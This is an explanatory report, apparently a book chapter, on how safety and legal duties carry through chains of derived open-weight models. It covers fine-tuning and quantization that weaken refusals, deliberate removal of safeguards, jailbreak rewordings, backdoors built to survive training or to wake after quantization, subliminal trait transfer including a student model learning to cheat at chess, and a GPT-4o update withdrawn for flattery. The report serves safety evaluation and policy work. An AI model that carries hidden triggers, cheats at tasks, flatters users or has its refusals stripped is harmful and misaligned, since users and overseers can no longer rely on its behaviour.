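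Owners have done little to test whether they can enforce these terms. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbids. Companies can also settle such matters privately, as Cursor and Moonshot apparently did over Composer 2.

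### Lost evidence and lost duties

Xu and colleagues stress that their horizon describes what the public can check, and that legal duties don't expire after a fixed number of steps. But how far down the chain a duty can continue after the evidence for it is gone depends on whether copyright protects the weights.

| Elm's licence information | If copyright protects Aspen's weights | If only contract law applies |
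|---|---|---|
| Repeats Aspen's terms | The terms apply | The terms bind users who accept them |
| Blank | The terms still apply | The terms probably don't bind users who never saw them |
| MIT, chosen by Elm's uploader | The terms still apply, and the label is misleading | The terms probably don't bind users who never saw them |

If copyright protects Aspen's weights, the licence terms still apply when Elm's uploader omits them, because the uploader can't give away rights that belong to the laboratory behind Aspen. An investigator who proves from the weights that Elm descends from Aspen can then look up the terms. If the licence is enforceable only as a contract, the omission can end later users' duty to follow the terms, because those users never agreed to them, and proving Elm's ancestry years afterwards wouldn't change that.

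Many organisations take the calculated risk of treating weights as copyrightable, according to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*. For a company that wants to use Elm, the cautious course is to follow the terms of every model Elm is derived from. But the company can do that only if it can identify those models, and some of their terms may be incompatible.

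## What happens to safety properties down the chain

Developers usually test a model's safety before release and publish results for that one set of weights. Suppose the laboratory behind Aspen reports that Aspen refuses 95% of harmful requests. The hospital changes the weights to make Briar, and everyone further down the chain changes them again, but the only published refusal rate may still be Aspen's. Fine-tuning or rounding the weights can weaken a safeguard, and a flaw planted in Aspen may survive every step. A model can also pick up another model's traits from training data alone.

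### Safeguards that weaken

A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and usually release the result as the "instruct" version. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the numbers that pass between layers. So modest changes to the weights might disrupt refusal.

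In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless general-purpose instructions, and both models then gave more harmful answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues describe this result in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) and test how repeatable it is. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two public instruction sets without safety-related questions, using five random seeds for each combination, and gave every checkpoint 440 harmful requests. Harmful answers rose substantially in every setting, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests for one seed and 82% for another.

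When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was much smaller, so the new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of retraining. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports a different control that also suggests this. Random changes to the weights, as large as those from fine-tuning, changed the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by only +0.3 and −0.3 points, whereas the fine-tuning itself raised it by 14.1 points. The rate also rose by 4.5 points after a round of fine-tuning that made the model better at its intended task, so a developer who checked only task performance would have missed the increase.

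Several studies have compared specialised models with their parents. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor–patient consultations, much as the hospital made Briar. The assistant did almost as well as its parent on medical exam questions but began to explain how to make illegal substances. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* covers chat models trained on 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages about bookings, and *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two released medical models with their Qwen3 parents in Japanese conversations.

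| Descendant | Measure (higher is safer) | Parent | Descendant's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical assistant (*SafeTune*) | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Booking-support models (*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*) | Strong refusals, average | 42.6% | Below 10% |
| II-Medical-8B (*JMedEthicBench*) | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| II-Medical-32B-Preview (*JMedEthicBench*) | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

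Results are less uniform for models that other people have uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's instruct version and found an average loss of 4.9 points on safety tests. But one of the eight is Meta's raw pretrained model, which never had the instruct version's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss is 3.1 points, most of it from Aegis-SFT-DPO.

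Aegis scores fairly close to the raw model on all four of the study's measures, so its developer may have started from the raw model. If so, Aegis never had safeguards. An evaluator who doesn't know the exact parent checkpoint can't tell whether a model lost its safeguards or never had them. The choice of checkpoint matters in other families too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports higher rates of unsafe answers for the other Olmo 3 variants than for Instruct.

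Fine-tuning doesn't always do lasting damage to safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. Both eight-billion-parameter models ended close to where they started, and only the smallest model was worse on average.

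Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a flaw in the measurements. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so some reported losses of safety may reflect incoherent answers rather than harmful ones.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. The same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical was safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Fine-tuning weakens refusal often enough that nobody should assume a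 fine-tuned model has kept its parent's safeguards, but the parent's score doesn't predict the size or direction of the change.

### Rounding and merging

Quantization can weaken a model's refusals even though it involves no new training. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. Eleven were four-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round. In seven of these, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved. The largest fall was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by more than eight points. In six copies made with Q4_K_M, a common four-bit setting for GGUF files, the judged refusal rate changed by no more than three points, although one copy failed Kadadekar's wider checks.

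Kaya found that four-bit rounding can make one model produce harmful output less often and another more often. One test used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% after rounding. The rounded copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop wasn't a clear gain in safety. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant shift in either test.

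To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors had an average effect close to zero, but reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of their effect. The result depends on the exact pattern of rounding, so the label "4-bit" is weak evidence of whether a copy still refuses what its parent refused. Q4_K_M shifted neither the Llama model nor the Qwen model, which agrees with Kadadekar's results.

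For merging, the simplest case to analyse is a blend of a model with its own fine-tuned version. If W is a weight in the parent and Δ is the change from fine-tuning, a merge with a one-quarter share of the fine-tuned model gives:

0.75 × W + 0.25 × (W + Δ) = W + 0.25 × Δ

*Lost in Refusal* tested these weights by scaling a fine-tuning change down to a quarter of its size. Unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the task score. Even a small share of a model with weakened safety can therefore make a merge less safe.

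Merging can also repair a model. *SafeTune* includes a method that blends weights in selected layers of the clinical assistant. This brought refusals back towards the original rate in under five seconds, with almost no loss of clinical accuracy. But neither experiment shows how Dogwood would behave. Dogwood is an average of Briar and Cedar, which learned different tasks, and nobody can calculate its refusal rate from theirs.

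Some developers remove safeguards on purpose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama 2 chat models went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1%. If someone quantizes such a model and names only the original root on the model card, a reader who relies on the root's safety report will be badly misled. A model's name is also an unreliable guide to its safety. The name of one model in Han and Takahashi's Llama group indicates that its developer removed its refusals, yet the model scored only 1.9 points below the instruct version on safety.

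### Flaws that persist

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues showed that someone could plant a backdoor in a pretrained model and have it survive fine-tuning by other people. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors could persist through several kinds of further training, including training meant to expose and correct bad behaviour. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues used distillation to pass backdoors from a teacher model to a student model.

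In all three studies, researchers built the flaw deliberately, and in some cases they designed it to last. The studies show that a flaw can remain after a model is renamed and trained further. Chang and colleagues, who summarise the studies, caution that this doesn't mean every trait survives every change. Because the models were specially built, the studies also can't show how often accidental flaws survive.

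A planted flaw can even stay inactive until someone modifies the model. Kadadekar and Kaya both cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after quantization. If Dogwood had such a flaw, only a test of Elm would reveal it.

Ordinary models can share weaknesses too. Attackers can optimise inputs, called adversarial prompts, to make a model misbehave. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models. Even if the hospital offered Briar only through an online service, an attacker could download Aspen and prepare the attack on it.

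The evidence that bias passes from parent to descendant is weaker. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned descendant, using pairs of cases that differ only in demographic details. The parent made biased judgements in six of 40 pairs and the descendant in 13. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, and the totals don't show whether the descendant repeated its parent's errors or made new ones.

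*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that refusal behavior is stable within a model family across sizes and generations. Developers often train different sizes separately, so copied weights can't fully explain this stability. A shared training recipe could also produce it. The audit also found that models from every developer consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people, so finding this weakness in both Aspen and Elm would not be enough to show that Elm inherited it.

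### Traits that pass through data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

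The two models needed a common origin. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models made from the same base, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy model with two weights shows why a shared base could matter. Its answer to an input (p, q) is p times the first weight plus q times the second. The base has weights (1, 1), and the teacher, which has acquired the trait, has (1.2, 1.1). The student starts as a copy of the base and learns from the teacher's answer to a single input, (1, 2). The teacher's answer is 3.4 and the student's is 3. The smallest change that closes the gap adds 0.08 to the first weight and 0.16 to the second:

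1 × 1.08 + 2 × 1.16 = 3.4

Suppose the input (1, 0) reveals the trait. The base model outputs 1, the teacher outputs 1.2, and the student now outputs 1.08. The student has moved 40% of the way to the teacher on an input that was not in its training data.

Cloud and colleagues argue more generally that, under certain conditions, a student neural network that starts from the same initial weights as its teacher moves toward the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about. In a student with a different base, weights at the same positions have different functions, so learning to copy the numbers does not necessarily transfer the trait.

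Later experiments showed that a common base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small research models whose starting weights and training order they could control. In the table, a run counts as successful if the student ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming that animal among successful runs only.

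| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Differences in the models or training might explain why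 one experiment found a small effect and the other none. Both suggest that, at least for number sequences, the risk is concentrated among related models.

Sharing a base model matters less when the student trains on richer data than numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed from one model family to another through ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and teacher-student pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than it seems, and transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left those names out of the calculation.

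A student can pick up harmful traits the same way it picks up a liking for cats. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so it had learned a weak backdoor from data containing neither names nor French. In another experiment, the number sequences came from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

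For the family of six, a record of training influence is therefore most informative alongside a record of weight lineage. Fern's weights don't descend from Briar's, so hidden traits in number-like data would probably have little effect on it. The risk would be greater if the developer of Cedar, Briar's sibling, had used the same data. Removing suspicious words from the data might not help. A more promising approach, described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is to mask the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would diverge. This removes most of the transfer but requires some idea of which traits to compare.

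### What an evaluator can do with a known parent

Some safety tools need the parent model as an input. Ogawa and colleagues cite a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan that uses the base model's weights and becomes less accurate without them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify a hidden trait from a student's LoRA adapter, using directions computed from the base. Someone with only Elm's file and no record of its ancestry could not use any of these tools as designed.

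Developers can also use a parent model to repair the safety of its descendants. Han and Takahashi calculate a "safety direction" once from an instruct model and turn it into a small adapter that fits the model's fine-tuned descendants. In their Llama group, the adapter raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than those models had lost. In the Qwen group, improving safety increased refusals of harmless requests and reduced general ability more than it did in the Llama group. To use such an adapter, a developer has to know which family a model belongs to.

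An evaluator who knows which operation was performed on a model can tell what to retest. The hospital trained Briar on medical text, so its evaluators should repeat the refusal tests and add medical ones. Whoever quantized Dogwood could run the same prompts through Dogwood and Elm and compare the results. Kaya recommends adding an eight-bit copy to such comparisons to measure background noise. In Kaya's tests, eight-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts but did not significantly change the overall rate of harmful answers. Without that baseline, an evaluator could easily mistake a few changed answers for a change in safety.

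### Working through a recall

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in Aspen and wants to warn the users of every descendant. The search starts at Aspen and follows the recorded links downwards. Assume that each link is on record with a probability of one half, independently of the others. To reach a model k steps away, the search needs all k links:

share found = (1/2)^k

It therefore reaches 50% of the descendants one step away, 25% of those two steps away and 12.5% of those three steps away. If Aspen had 100 descendants at the first step, 40 at the second and 16 at the third, the search would find 50, 10 and 2 of them on average. That is 62 out of 156, or about 40%. A missing link near the top hides the most models, because the search misses every model below it, even if all the later uploaders filled in their parent fields correctly.

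Better records help most with distant descendants:

| Chance that a link is on record | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 68.5% (popular text models in Chen and colleagues' sample) | 68.5% | 47% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

Merged models are easier to find because more than one route leads to them. Each of Dogwood's two routes from Aspen has a one-quarter chance of being complete, so the chance that at least one is complete is 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%. For Elm, which adds one more link, the chance is about 22%.

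Missing links on a real hub won't be independent. If one uploader made a whole chain of models with a script that records either every parent or none, the search would have a 50% chance of reaching the last model, however long the chain is. Comparing weights can recover some missing links, but only for models that the researcher thinks to check.

Even a complete list would not allow a recall in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using copies they already have. With the list, the researcher would still know whom to warn and which models to retest. Some would turn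 out to be harmless, because later training can remove a flaw.

### Testing every model directly

A parent model's results predict so little about its descendants' safeguards that one could ignore ancestry and test every released model directly, which also works when the model card is blank. Khan and colleagues call for explicit re-evaluation after fine-tuning, and Kadadekar argues that good text quality never justifies skipping safety tests on a quantized copy.

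The burden of testing depends on who does it. Han and Takahashi's test set has 12,538 prompts. At one answer per second, a single machine would need about three and a half hours per model, which is a nuisance for a hobbyist who quantizes hundreds of them. Testing 24,686 models, the size of the popular text-generation group that Chen and colleagues sampled from, would require about 310 million answers. Generating them would take one machine almost ten years, or 100 machines about five weeks. A large platform could afford that, even if judging the answers doubled the cost, but it would have to keep testing as new models arrived.

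Direct tests also miss harmful compliance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective rewording. Automated judges can also be wrong. In Kaya's test with a supplied opening, an automated judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while a human reader labeled 38.3% harmful, mostly because the two treated cut-off replies differently.

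Backdoors are even harder to find this way. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, a test with 12,538 ordinary requests has only about a 1.2% chance of including it. But once someone has found the trigger in Aspen, checking a descendant takes few prompts. Even if the trigger works only 23.5% of the time, as in the French experiment, 20 prompts containing it have a better than 99% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. The tester needs to know only the trigger and that Elm comes from Aspen.

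## Who answers in law for a modified model

Briar needs new safety tests because the hospital changed Aspen's weights, but the law may not require the hospital to run them or to tell anyone about the change. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on this question. It places most duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, so a fine-tuner's duties depend largely on whether it counts as one.

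### Duties of a model's provider

A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model or has an office in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model uploaded to a hub is the developer who uploaded it, not the hub. The rules cover only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, so the hobbyist who made Dogwood may fall outside them.

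The Act's central provision on these models, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces as amended in July 2026, contains four duties:

| Duty | For whom | If the model is open source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Exempt |
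| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | No set recipient | Still required |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Still required |

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations).

Most models on the Hugging Face Hub are too small for any of these duties. The Commission roughly counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not count, however much computing power its training took. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to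 The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Together they would be a tiny share of the models on the hub.

The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April and July 2026, while the Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives July 18, 2025. Both give the same threshold of 10²³.

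### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or that require a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence has such a user limit, so it appears not to qualify.

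Other cases are less clear. A licence may ban uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and non-discriminatory, so whether a responsible-use licence passes depends on which uses it forbids. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires attribution in large-scale commercial use. The guidelines allow attribution requirements but not usage restrictions that depend on scale, and this condition could be read as either.

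An exempt developer doesn't have to tell the authorities or other companies how much computing power the training took. Even without the exemption, a company that builds on the model has no clear right to the figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists it as part of the file for authorities, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* leaves it out of the minimum information for downstream companies. But a company that modifies the model may need this figure to find out whether it has become a provider.

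### The one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute (the total number of operations) used to train the original model.

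The Commission reasons that such a large modification probably involved a lot of new data and changed the model in ways its original developer could not have foreseen. It chose a ratio because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models differently. It also concedes that few modifications currently reach a third.

A modifier who can't be expected to know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise.

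The Arabic model that MiniMax trained for the Saudi company HUMAIN provides realistic numbers. It uses 23 billion parameters at a time, and its further training took more than one trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

The guidelines give this formula with the total number of parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. HUMAIN's model isn't dense, and using all 428 billion of its parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁴, nearly 19 times as much.

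Suppose an unrelated company downloads the same parent model, gives it the same further training and offers the result in Europe. Whether the company is a provider depends on the parent:

| What the company knows about the parent | Limit (operations) | Is the company a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2 trillion tokens | 9.2 × 10²² | Yes |
| Trained on 20 trillion tokens | 9.2 × 10²³ | No |
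| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

If the parent's developer used 20 trillion tokens, the company added only 5% to the original training. The company has no provider duties if the developer publishes that number, but it does if the developer keeps the number secret and the company can't estimate it. Even then, it would have no provider duties if the parent were a systemic-risk model. But a model with 23 billion active parameters would need about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the parent would probably enter the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designated it.

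The company might avoid the substitute limit by estimating the parent's compute. The guidelines allow any method that should be accurate to within 30%, including one based on the number of chips and the length of the training run. But the company may know only that the parent must have seen far more than three trillion tokens. One trillion would then be less than a third of the parent's total, which logically settles the question, but the company still wouldn't have an estimate accurate to within 30%. The guidelines don't cover this situation, but a regulator who insisted on the substitute limit would defeat the purpose of the test.

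HUMAIN's position is different because it commissioned the work from the parent model's developer. If HUMAIN placed the model on the EU market under its own name, it could be the provider simply because it had the model developed. It could also ask MiniMax for the missing figure.

Smaller projects can fall below the limit regardless of what the parent model's developer discloses. Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 builds on a 32-billion-parameter model, with further training on more than 100 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens, that training takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations, which is below even the lower substitute limit. Crossing that limit would have taken about 174 billion tokens.

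### Changes that take little compute

Compute is a poor measure of some changes that matter for safety. Quantizing a model or removing its refusals could make it more dangerous while using far less than a third of the original compute. Under its general principle, the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider if the change in systemic risk were significant, but the compute indicator would not flag the case.

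Teichmann (2026) argues for dividing duties among model makers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under those criteria, there is a strong case for holding someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals responsible for the result, since that person controlled the change and could foresee its effect. However, developers would find these criteria much harder to apply to themselves than a numerical threshold.

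The test also applies to each modification separately. If the hospital used 30% of Aspen's compute to make Briar, and the makers of Gorse used the same amount again, neither would cross the limit. Gorse would have had 60% more training than Aspen, but these rules would not have required anyone to document the added training.

Merging models can cause training compute to be counted twice. The European Commission includes the compute behind merged or inherited weights when deciding whether a model has reached 10²⁵ operations, the level at which systemic risk is presumed. Suppose Briar and Cedar both derive from Aspen, whose training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and each added almost nothing. Adding their totals for Dogwood, a merge of the two, gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, which passes the threshold only because Aspen's training is counted twice. It makes sense to count it once, but the Commission's guidelines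 don't mention shared ancestors, and only someone who knows that both parents came from Aspen could make the correction.

For distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Fern's developer would therefore not count the compute used to train Briar, but would count the compute used to generate Fern's training text with Briar, unless that text was publicly available.

### What a modifier must disclose

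A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The technical file covers the changes, while the copyright policy and the public summary cover the data used to make them. If the modifier releases the modified model as open source and it has no systemic risk, only the policy and the summary are required.

The summary is the more useful of the two for tracing ancestry. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes an entry called "Model dependencies", where the modifier names the model it started from and links to that model's summary if there is one. This entry is compulsory, unlike the base_model field on the hub, but it applies only to modifiers who count as providers, and only when the parent model is a general-purpose model already on the EU market.

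The voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance has a similar entry. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form in which signatories list the parent models and their versions for both authorities and downstream companies. Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after release. Since exempt open-source providers don't have to follow this chapter, it will mostly add to the record for models that are closed, restrictively licensed or very large.

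In the public summary, developers must also name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic data, including models that gave feedback during reinforcement learning. Ai2's use of Qwen3-32B to judge Olmo 3's answers is an example of such feedback. However, the template leaves out models used to clean or enrich data, and it lists public datasets without the models that helped make them. SmolLM3's summary could therefore name FineMath without mentioning that Llama's ratings helped select its pages.

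### When the parent is missing from the record

A modifier who has to name the parent model and doesn't may be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has had the power to impose such fines since August 2, 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate the model and order its withdrawal from the market. Companies that build on a model can submit reasoned complaints about its provider, and a weight comparison showing an undeclared parent could support such a complaint.

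For most fine-tuned models, though, leaving out the parent doesn't breach these duties, because the modifier doesn't become a provider. The omission may still breach the parent's licence. A company that falsely claims to have trained the model from scratch is in effect claiming to be the provider of the whole model. Unless it is exempt, the authorities can then ask it for documentation of that training.

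An undeclared parent can also lead the next modifier to misjudge whether it has become a provider. Suppose Aspen's training took 10²⁴ operations and the hospital added 10²³, but Briar's card mentions only the hospital's training. A company that fine-tunes Briar with 5 × 10²² operations will conclude that it has used half as much compute as the original training and has become a provider. With Aspen's training included, the share is under 5%. The guidelines explain what to do about unknown compute but not about an unknown parent, and this company would have no reason to think that anything was missing.

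### High-risk systems and the new dates

A company that builds a model into a product can have duties for the finished "AI system" even if it never becomes the provider of a model. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as a safety component in a medical device. The EU postponed these rules in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27. The dates below come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the Commission.

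| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Providers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for high-risk systems cover those already in service when the rules start to apply only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing Briar with an unrelated model would probably be such a change. Replacing it with a four-bit copy is harder to judge, although rounding the weights can alter how a model responds to harmful requests.

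If the hospital sells a diagnostic device that uses Briar, it may have until August 2028 to meet the high-risk rules. It will then need to understand the model inside its device, but the open-source exemption may mean that Aspen's developer doesn't have to give it any documentation. The hospital can run its own tests, but it can't use them to reconstruct Aspen's training history.

### American rules

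The United States has relied less on general duties for model developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That July, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST.

California has passed two transparency laws that treat modifiers differently. One of them, AB 2013, covers training data and took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, including through fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. They must publish a summary of the datasets used and disclose any use of synthetic data. A fine-tuner far below the EU's one-third limit could therefore have to publish in California, though the law as passed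 does not require them to name the parent model.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers only "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. That count includes the original training run and any later training that a developer applies to an earlier model. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether the law covers a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the other company would have used nearly all the compute. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

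Government buyers have focused on the developer's nationality. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress that June, would restrict federal agencies' use of AI from companies in China and other adversary countries. Banning an app addresses the risk that user data will reach the company that runs it, but does not determine whether an agency may use an American company's model that was built from DeepSeek's weights and runs on American servers.

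### Chinese rules

China regulates mainly the services that companies offer to the public. According to *Beyond the Binary*, its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not cover research or internal use if the developer offers no service to the public in mainland China.

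Technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 require a company that builds its service on another developer's foundation model to choose one that is already on file. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator, also told operators to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A Chinese service built on Briar would therefore have to identify a filed model to its users, whereas in the EU a small modifier may not have to identify any. But the filing number identifies only the filed model, so if that model were Briar, users would not learn about Aspen from it.

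These rules leave open how far China will let developers release weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster infers that officials have not so far considered the risks of releases such as Kimi K3 unacceptable, since they could have stopped these releases but did not.

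### Judging a model by its country

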